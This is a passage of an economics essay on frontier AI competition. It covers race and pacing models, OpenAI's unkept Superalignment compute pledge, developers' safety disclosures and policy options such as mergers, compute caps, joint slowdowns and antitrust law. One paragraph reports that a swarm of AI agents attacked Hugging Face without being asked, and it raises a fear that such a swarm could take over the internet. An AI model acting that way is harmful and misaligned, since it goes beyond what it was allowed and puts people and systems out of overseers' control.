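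In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would choose to pace, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up. In their model, firms can raise capability at a maximum rate of 1, while safety advances at a steady rate g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it goes at full speed and falls at rate β when its rival does.

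Suppose the hazard does not depend on how far capability is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below (1 – g)(α – β), the firms cannot keep each other to a safe pace. If it is above (1 – g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of what the other firm does no longer is. Between those two levels, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

For example, let α be 8% a year and β 4%, with safety advancing at half the maximum speed of capability. Below a hazard of 2% a year, pacing is not an equilibrium. Between 2% and 4%, the firms may either pace or race. Above 4%, racing whatever the other firm does is no longer an equilibrium. If profits responded ten times as strongly to capability, these thresholds would rise to 20% and 40%, making restraint much harder to sustain.

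By the same calculation, a monopolist can be less willing to hold back than two equal firms. With no rival to reduce its profit, the monopolist gains the full 8% from going at full speed, so it would hold back only if the hazard were above 4%. Two equal firms that advance together gain only 4%, since each one's progress reduces the other's profit. At a hazard of 3%, they could therefore tacitly agree to hold back, while a monopolist would go at full speed.

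Pacing requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If firms use new models internally before releasing them, one can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay in noticing can make pacing impossible. A merger would remove this problem, because a single developer knows how capable its own models are.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives a less favorable result for competition. In its model, a firm that stops development can't start again, so it can't threaten to resume racing if its rival continues. Two firms then never stop before a monopolist would. In one example, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at 1.9 units of capability, while two evenly matched firms could go as far as 3.5, or further if each took time to notice that the other had stopped.

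In that paper, a larger market can also make firms stop earlier. When profits are already large, a given technical advance raises them by a smaller percentage, while a disaster would still destroy all of them. Monopoly profits could have a similar effect because they give a developer more to lose.

### Releasing first or waiting

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms release a technology they have already developed. Each of two firms can release its AI now or test it first and decide later. The firm that releases first wins a larger market share. Its release also shows everyone whether its AI is safe, and because the firms use similar methods, the other firm learns something about its own AI.

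Choi and colleagues compare rivals' choices with those that would maximize their joint profit, the goal of a merged company. The difference depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe.

- If the risk is fairly low, rivals may release too early, because each wants the larger market share.
- At a higher risk, they may release too late, because each would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe.
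- If the risk is high enough, both rivals and a merged company wait.

A merger would therefore delay release in the first case and bring it forward in the second. Early release is more likely when being first is a bigger advantage and when the two technologies are more alike. Each firm may also release early only because it expects the other to. But a merged company's timing isn't necessarily best for society, because the company doesn't bear all the harm from an unsafe release or receive all the benefit from a safe one.

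### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that firms calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

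The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 choices by 338 people was that players copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

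The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Being ahead did not make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe.

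Every race in the experiment had two players with equal resources, so the results can't show whether a third player or a larger budget would have made players more reckless. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt every developer. But the copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of two rivals that hold back only while each expects the other to do the same.

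## Do higher profits pay for safety as well as speed?

A developer with large profits could hire more safety researchers and give them more chips, or it could hold back a finished model for months of testing and still pay its bills. Safety research mostly costs money, but testing mostly takes time, which a developer can spare only if its rivals are far enough behind.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list other costs of safety. A safe product may be less useful, like a self-driving car with a low speed limit, and a company may have to turn down profitable work, such as some kinds of facial recognition. A company that can afford these costs may still choose to avoid them. Customers have trouble judging how safe a complex AI system is, so they may not pay more for a safer one, and some accidents harm people who never bought the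 product.

### Money for safety research

A larger safety budget lowers risk only if researchers can turn the money into methods that work, and those methods improve faster than the danger grows from the extra capability that the same profits fund. Competitors' reactions also affect risk, because safer methods can encourage everyone to move faster.

In Gan's model of three racing labs, raising every lab's safety share from 5% of its compute to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Five times as much compute makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn requires no compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The labs also put more of their compute into capability research, 75% instead of 50%, because delay would now reduce the danger by less. That leaves no compute for customers.

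In this model, extra time lowers the probability more than a larger safety share does. A shared rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by up to a year would cut the probability to 47%, even with only 5% of compute going to safety. Without a limit on the delay, the probability would be 6%, and raising the safety share to 25% would lower it only to 4%. But the comparison favors time partly because the model assumes that safety research does not speed up when a lab's total compute grows.

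### Does cheaper compute make AI safer?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens to safety when the price of compute changes. Each developer buys compute and divides it between capability and safety:

capability = B × (capability compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ capability^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and capability grow with compute, and θ sets how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of all developers' total capability. A disaster cancels the prize and leaves every developer with a loss.

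If a developer uses c times as much compute for both safety and capability, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α – θβ). For identical developers, cheaper compute therefore makes a disaster less likely only if α is greater than θβ. When θ is 1, this means safety has to grow faster with spending than capability does. Jensen and colleagues tested this result on many combinations of values but did not prove it.

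Suppose there are two developers, θ is 1, and each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. Each starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1 against. If α is 0.75 and β is 0.25, quadrupling both kinds of compute raises those odds to 18 to 1, so the chance of disaster falls to about 5%. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.75, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and the chance rises to 18%.

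However, developers would change how they divide their compute, shifting it toward capability as their systems become safer and toward safety as their systems become more dangerous. With these adjustments, the model gives smaller changes in the same directions.

| Chance that at least one developer causes a disaster | Safety grows faster (α = 0.75, β = 0.25) | Capability grows faster (α = 0.25, β = 0.75) |
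|---|---|---|
| At the start | 19% | 19% |
| Compute becomes 75% cheaper | 14% | 23% |
| Each developer's budget quadruples | 13% | 24% |

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy as much compute as they think worthwhile, so giving them more cash would change nothing. The row on budgets instead assumes that each developer has a fixed budget and wants to spend all of it, that both developers get richer together, and that their extra spending doesn't raise the price of chips. Four times the money then buys the same compute as a price cut of three-quarters. Higher profits therefore affect safety in this model only if developers face a financing constraint, which the argument about speed also requires.

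Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, but they note that there is far less research on how safety scales than on how capability does. Keeping a chatbot harmless may also be a poor guide to controlling AI that can do its own research. (The race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gave a similarly divided answer about resources, which depended on the number of firms.)

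Concentration can also make one developer much richer than the others. Jensen and colleagues find that as compute gets cheaper for a single developer, safety may at first decline. If the discount is large enough, the other developers can no longer compete, and the favored one can spend freely on safety until the chance of disaster is close to zero. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the research, explains that a small advantage can be especially dangerous because developers that are behind may cut safety to catch up. A moderately dominant developer could make the industry less safe than equal rivals or an overwhelming leader would. The result for an overwhelming leader assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that earns more by having better AI sooner would still have a reason to hurry after its rivals had given up.

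### Spending a lead on testing

Askell and colleagues note that the further a front-runner is ahead of the next company, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. But a lead makes AI safer only if it lasts longer than safety testing takes and the developer doesn't use the time to start on its next model instead. It also requires that the tests find problems the developer can fix and that no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

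Monopoly profits make it easier to afford a delay for safety testing, but they also make the delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would earn 100 a month until a follower matches it six months from now. Two months of testing before release would reduce the total from 600 to 400. If market power doubled the monthly profit, the same tests would cost the developer 400 instead of 200. A longer lead helps more clearly, because if the follower were a year away, two months of testing would cost a sixth of the profit instead of a third.

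Developers have recently become less willing to pause on their own. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to do so if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that this system of voluntary pledges began to weaken before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

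A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, one of the most profitable companies in the world, which would still earn money from search if a model were delayed. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, yet Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share-sale filing that it would not pace development unless the rest of the industry did too.

Gan's model offers some support for this reluctance. If one of three labs slowed to the pace of a common rule, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. That is still a large benefit, but the lab that slowed down would have a much smaller chance of winning the prize.

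In 2026 the US government obtained some testing time that developers had not offered. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted to assess its capabilities. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. Neither delay depended on the developer's profits or the size of its lead.

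### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

According to Kahn's half-dozen sources, the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, and the shortage held back its more ambitious projects. Tech Brew, summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share of compute at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Jan Leike, one of the team's two heads, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned the rest. Fortune (2024) later named eight more researchers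 who had left the company, including cofounder John Schulman.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would soon have become a small part of its total, because the company based the amount on what it had in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. If its compute had tripled every year from 2023, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. A promise of a fixed amount does not increase safety research as revenue grows.

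OpenAI was short of profits in 2023, but it had the chips it promised, and its leaders chose to use them for other work. The team's share understates the company's total safety effort, since other teams contributed too. In reply to Leike, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

More recently, OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, made an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", which includes safety research and independent testing. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if the whole $1 billion went to AI resilience, it would equal only about 2% of that compute spending.

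### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute asked developers roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. In the published answers, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". The table compares the five leading American developers' answers with their finances, taken from the accounts discussed earlier. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades after reviewing evidence available up to June 2026.

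| Developer | Finances | Disclosure about safety staff | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Operating loss of $0.6 billion in the third quarter; $131 billion on hand | Names teams, no number | C+ |
| OpenAI | Costs about $21 billion above revenue in 2025 | Names research areas, no number | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion in the third quarter | No number | C |
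| Meta | Cash flow covers capital spending of $125–145 billion in 2026 | Names teams, no number | D+ |
| xAI | No comparable figure | Did not answer the survey | F |

None of these answers shows how much money or compute a developer puts into safety, so it is impossible to tell whether Google spends a larger share of its budget on safety than Anthropic does, or whether either company's share rises with its profits.

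The grades don't follow profits. Anthropic has the best grade despite its operating loss, and Meta has a D+ despite its enormous cash flow. They don't follow compute either, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had much less of it than OpenAI at the end of 2025. But five firms are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, because a correlation in a sample that small has to be about 0.88 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even then, something else might explain it, such as the founders' beliefs or the kind of customers a company has. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, so a developer that sells mainly to businesses may have more reason to invest in safety than an equally profitable one that sells to the public.

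The grades are also an imperfect measure of safety because they depend partly on openness. For example, one of the 37 indicators is whether the company engaged with the survey. A developer that spent heavily on safety but disclosed little about it would get a poor grade.

Another approach is to look at how the models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differed widely in safety when acting as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models did worst. But results like these don't show how much a developer spent on safety either.

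### Who gets the surplus?

Owners, lenders and suppliers have claims on a developer's money, so even a profitable developer may have little free to spend on caution. Tech Brew describes an early example from the notes of Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei wanted OpenAI's charter to require it to stop competing with any company that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that company instead. As Microsoft's 2019 investment closed, Amodei discovered that the deal let Microsoft veto any such merger. The account comes from a competitor, but it shows how an investor can gain control over a safety commitment before there are any profits to divide.

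Anthropic's founders have more freedom. Mowshowitz explains that a special class of share lets them largely run the company while they stay, so ordinary shareholders would find it hard to make them pay out its cash.

But Google can make part of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so a long delay could lose the company financing as well as customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. If Anthropic believes this, it will find it hard to treat any of its cash as spare.

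## What would merger, antitrust and slowdown policies do to profits and speed?

Frontier developers have been reluctant to slow down alone. In 2026 the heads of several called for limits that would slow everyone at once, and critics answered that such limits would protect the companies' profits. Both may be right, because a policy can raise profits while reducing speed. The effect of each policy depends on how it changes current rents, expected rents and pressure from rivals.

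### The 2026 dispute over pacing

By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The signers included cofounders, chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics called the statement naive about China. They also suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, and asked why the labs didn't just stop the work they controlled.

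On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

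In the essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly, and thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

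Trent (2026) noted in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. It rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

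Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, made an economic objection to a moratorium. Customers can switch chatbots so easily that each developer has to keep paying for new models just to keep them. Developers could end that expense by agreeing not to compete, but the agreement would be illegal, and customers could still switch to Chinese open-weight models, which are only about four months behind. Doctorow argued that alarm about superintelligence could solve both problems, because the government might then permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

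Doctorow also wrote that AI companies lose money on every new customer. This conflicts with Anthropic's accounts, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Any developer that spends billions of dollars a year to keep up with its rivals would be more profitable if all of them agreed to spend less.

Other critics accepted that the developers were sincere. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought that safety was the motive for pacing but that pacing would also solve several business problems, such as models improving faster than customers learn to use them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that its worries had not led it to delay its share sale. Critics quoted in Allyn's (2026) National Public Radio report, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, said a slowdown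 could entrench the largest labs just as others were trying to catch up.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and lists Anthropic and Nvidia as attending the meeting.

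The accord sets no limit on how fast companies may make their AI more capable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

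Audits would slow development only if companies waited for the results. Audits would have little effect on profits, since an audit costs far less than a training run. Binding audits would favor large developers slightly, because they could spread the cost over more sales.

### Merging developers

In the earlier Cournot example, a merger between two of three equal developers would raise the profit of each remaining developer from 25 to 44. If developers can spend only what they earn, the largest training run would then grow by 78%, which takes about four months at the present pace. But developers also race less hard when they have fewer rivals, and in Gan's main case, going from three labs to two lengthens the takeoff by nearly ten months. A merger therefore speeds up development only if developers are short of money and would not slow down much with one fewer rival.

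People have proposed pooling AI development for opposite reasons. Vipra and Korinek saw a responsible monopoly as a way to gain time. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 so that the United States would reach AGI first. Forethought doubted that a single pooled project would be faster.

American merger rules would make a deal between leading developers difficult. Under their 2023 guidelines, the competition agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. If the largest provider on OpenRouter, with 19% of usage, bought one with 15%, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, or 570 points, to about 1,720. That is just below 1,800, but the agencies would still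 presume the merger illegal because the combined share would be 34%.

A merger that reduced racing at home would leave rivals abroad untouched, so the merged company might still have a reason to hurry.

### Breaking up or separating companies

Breaking up a developer would have roughly the reverse effect of a merger. Both successors could keep a copy of its trained models, so capability would not fall at first, but each would have only half its chips. That would set back the largest training run by one doubling of compute, or about five months. The extra rival would push all developers to move faster, and each would expect smaller rents from its next model.

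A government could instead separate an AI developer from its profitable parent. If Google DeepMind became independent of Alphabet, it would lose its direct access to profits from search and depend on investors for money. But it would also have no search business to protect, so the replacement effect would no longer give it a reason to develop AI more slowly.

In November 2024, the US Justice Department asked the court in the Google search case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025 because of possible unintended consequences. Forcing Google to sell would have reduced its influence over a competitor, but it could also have deprived that competitor of an important source of money.

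The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that antitrust cases against American technology companies make no sense while the United States is competing with China over AI. Karpf favors tougher enforcement and cites the view of Lina Khan, who used to run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The Civitas argument is strongest against a breakup that divides scarce chips, and weaker against separating a company's AI business from its search business, which would leave the total number of chips unchanged.

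### Regulating prices

A price cap lowers current profits but can increase sales. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 cents on each of 10 billion answers, for a profit of $1 billion, and would sell another billion answers for every cent it took off the price. If a regulator caps the price 5 cents lower, the monopolist sells 15 billion answers and earns $750 million, a quarter less than before. It also needs 50% more compute to serve its customers. If chips are scarce, serving them could slow training more than the lost profit does.

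A cap's effect on the monopolist's incentive to innovate depends on which models it covers. The monopolist in the earlier example earns 100 from its old model and would earn 150 from a new one, so it gains 50 by innovating. A cap that cut both profits by a quarter would reduce that gain to 37.5. A cap that cut only the old model's profit by a quarter would raise the gain to 75, because the monopolist would give up less profit by replacing that model.

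Vipra and Korinek favor regulating AI companies like public utilities, mainly to promote safety and open markets. Goldstein and Salib object that a regulator wouldn't know which research to pay for. AT&T's regulators let it cover research costs through telephone rates, but it had no close rivals.

Capping the price of chips would instead speed up AI, if manufacturers could meet the extra demand. Foreign developers that bought the same chips would benefit too.

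### Requiring open-weight release

A government could require developers to publish their models' parameters a set time after launch. Suppose a model costs 300 to train and earns 100 a month until a free copy is available. With a six-month delay, the developer makes a profit of 300. With a two-month delay, it loses 100, so a developer that expects this loss won't train the model.

A requirement to publish after six months would change little if open-weight developers already catch up in four, as Doctorow says. A shorter delay would reduce the money for the next model and the reward for building it. Developers would also have less reason to race, because being first would be worth less. But followers would speed up, since they could build on the leader's model without training their own.

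Even without a rule, customers can reduce a developer's rents by making its model easy to replace. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that Copilot products would use software that rotates among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, including any open-weight model.

Doctorow thinks open-weight models would prevent the big American developers from forming a successful cartel. Opponents of requiring developers to release weights can point out that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, and that anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Foreign competitors would also get the model, which would shrink any national lead a government wanted to protect.

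### Taxing excess profits

A tax on monopoly rent doesn't have to stop a worthwhile project. Suppose a new model costs 90 and brings an entrant 150 in revenue, for a gain of 60. A 50% tax on the gain leaves 30, so the entrant still builds it. If the entrant can't deduct the cost, the same tax takes 75 and leaves it with a loss of 15.

Even a well-designed tax takes cash from developers. A developer that depended on retained profits and lost half of them to the tax would fall about five months behind, whereas one that relied on investors might lose little time. Developers that make a loss would pay nothing, so the tax would give them an advantage over profitable rivals.

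The effect also depends on whose rents the government taxes. A tax on Nvidia's pure profit would not change the chip price that earns Nvidia the most, so developers could buy as many chips as before. Nvidia would have less money to invest in its customers, but some of the tax would come out of the large sums it pays its shareholders.

### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a voluntary version called the windfall clause. A developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large compared with the world economy. The promise costs little now, because the developer probably won't have to pay, and it may earn goodwill.

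For example, a clause might take 1% of the part of a company's annual profit that falls between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of the part between 1% and 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would start paying once its annual profit passed $120 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing. Nvidia, whose net income is running at about $261 billion a year, would owe about $1.4 billion if it had signed. A clause that only AI developers signed could therefore miss the largest rents in the supply chain.

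A windfall clause would leave current rents and budgets the same but make winning worth less. Under Gan's condition for accepting a delay, halving the winner's prize would weaken a race among three labs almost as much as removing one of them. The 2021 paper that added a windfall clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model found that firms would often gain by signing, especially in more dangerous races. But a developer that refused to sign, or a rival abroad, would still keep the whole prize if it won, so it would have as much reason to hurry as before.

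### Capping training compute

A cap on the size of training runs would slow progress directly. Frontier training compute now doubles about 2.3 times a year, and better methods halve the compute needed to train a given model about 1.5 times a year. Together these are equivalent to about 3.8 doublings of compute a year. If a cap stopped compute growth and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 40% of its former pace.

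It could be somewhat faster or slower than that. Developers would have spare chips for experiments, which could speed up the search for better methods. But some methods help only in larger models.

A cap on training compute would make retained profits less useful, because no developer could use them to buy a larger training run than its rivals. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would catch up at the cap in about ten months at the present pace of compute growth, and rents from scale would then disappear. Developers would compete on methods, data and products instead.

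The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies catastrophic risk from AI, has proposed an international cap on training compute. Amodei's proposed speed limit aims more narrowly to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development. Both proposals need inspectors who can see what happens inside a data center. If only some countries adopted a cap, developers in those countries would lose the advantage of having more chips.

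### A joint slowdown

In a joint slowdown, developers raise capability more slowly, by agreement or because a government requires it, but keep selling their existing models. Their current profits would probably rise because they would spend less on training. If training's share of Anthropic's compute spending has not changed since 2025, training cost an average of nearly $4 billion a quarter in 2026. Halving that cost would have turned the third quarter's operating loss into an operating profit of about $1.3 billion, provided the company could either use the freed capacity to serve customers or stop paying for it.

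Expected rents depend on whom the slowdown covers. If it covers only four leading developers, followers can match their models within months and sell similar ones cheaply. The leaders would spend less on research but would soon have little to sell that followers didn't also offer. If it covers everyone who reaches the frontier, followers can catch up but not overtake, so the leaders still lose much of their advantage. The leaders keep both their customers and their research savings only if the rules also keep followers out, for instance by banning open-weight models. The concern that a slowdown would entrench incumbents therefore applies mostly to rules that keep followers out.

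A common limit also removes most of the reason to race, so in Gan's model it slows development much more than a merger does. Developers would then compete on price, service and products built around existing models.

### Why the restart could be fast

Developers can build up money and chips during a slowdown. Suppose a developer has $40 billion a year left after paying for staff and serving customers, and normally spends all of it on compute for research. A two-year slowdown cuts this spending to $10 billion a year while sales continue. The developer saves $60 billion, so in the first year afterward it can spend $100 billion, or 2.5 times its old budget.

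Each dollar also buys about 32% more compute each year, on Korinek and Vipra's figures, or about 75% more after two years. The developer can therefore restart with about 4.4 times its old research compute (2.5 × 1.75).

Without the slowdown, compute growing fivefold a year would have reached 25 times the old level by then. If the developer restarts with K times its old compute, the delay that remains, in months, is:

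24 – 12 × log K / log 5

| During the two-year slowdown | Compute at the restart (old level = 1) | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays its savings out to shareholders | 1.75 | 20 months |
| It keeps its savings | 4.4 | 13 months |
| It keeps its savings, and growing sales double its yearly surplus by the restart | 7 | 9–10 months |
| It adds chips on the old schedule and uses them to serve customers | 25 | None |
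| A rule holds research compute at its old level until the restart, then lets it grow fivefold a year | 1 | 24 months |

Savings give a temporary boost, because the developer can spend them only once. Chips matter more, because new ones would keep arriving during a slowdown. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay for computing capacity for years ahead, whether or not it uses it. The company could sell the chips' output to customers until the limits ended, then move many of the chips to research that same day.

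Even if research compute fully caught up afterward, the slowdown would have given safety researchers two years to study existing models. But capability could then jump past several generations of models that nobody had tested. The jump would be smaller if research compute had grown more slowly during those two years instead of stopping. At 2.2-fold growth a year, it would reach five times its old level, and a developer with enough chips for 25 times the old level could raise it only fivefold when the slowdown ended.

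*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that a slower start can make AI development faster later: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." That possibility gives people who want the slowdown to last a reason to write rules for how it ends.

The most direct rule is a limit on how quickly research compute can grow after the restart, as in the last row of the table. Regulators could also require developers to pass a safety test before each increase in capability, so that reaching a set date or having enough cash would not be sufficient. If developers had to give their savings to safety research, customers or shareholders, they would still have their chips. A limit on all AI chips would deal with both the cash and the chips, but it would also deprive customers of computing power unrelated to frontier research.

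The stockpile also makes cheating more tempting. A developer with 25 times its old compute could repeat a year of its former research in about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that slow detection can make pacing impossible would be especially relevant then, because inspectors would need to notice a violation within days.

Karpf doubts that the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could do this. Bank supervisors can work inside a bank because the government requires banks to admit them and backs them with large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would depend on the company's permission, and might earn far less than its employees and hope to be hired there. Evaluators with legal powers and public salaries would answer much of this objection.

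### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements among competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal per se, which means that whoever brings the case doesn't have to prove the agreement did harm, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits.

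An agreement on the pace of research could fall on either side of this line. Developers would call it a safety standard, but an opponent would say it limits output, because customers get fewer new models and get them later. A shared test that every model must pass is easier to defend than a shared calendar of release dates, and an agreement on prices would be almost impossible to defend.

Antitrust authorities have treated carmakers' agreements to slow down a technology as illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler. Unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the technology that AI developers would be slowing down might endanger it.

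That difference may not help them in an American court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's warning about a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" is a similar claim.

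Antitrust law is more lenient toward companies that do research together. Since 1984 a federal statute has applied the rule of reason to joint research ventures and, if they notify the government, limited the damages they may have to pay. The statute gives little help to companies that agree to restrict their separate research. In guidelines issued in 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC also said they would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. A pact among about four leading developers would leave no comparable effort to compete with it.

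The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and began a joint inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. In a comment to the inquiry, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University said the main question should be whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that standard, a joint slowdown would be harder to justify than shared safety research, because the purpose of a slowdown is to restrict new models.

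In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. An article in Lawfare proposed new guidance under which the antitrust agencies would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This could encourage developers to share their safety findings, but it would not bind courts or stop private lawsuits.

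Doctorow expects the companies to get a consent decree that excuses their pact. A decree would have a similar weakness, since it would settle only the federal government's case and leave customers and state governments free to sue. An act of Congress could give firmer protection. Congress could also impose the limits itself, so that developers wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law.

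Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption confined to safety tests and research limits would remove less competition than one that also covered prices or customers. But rivals would still meet to discuss their future products and could easily discuss prices too, so officials would have reason to attend.

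### Rivals abroad

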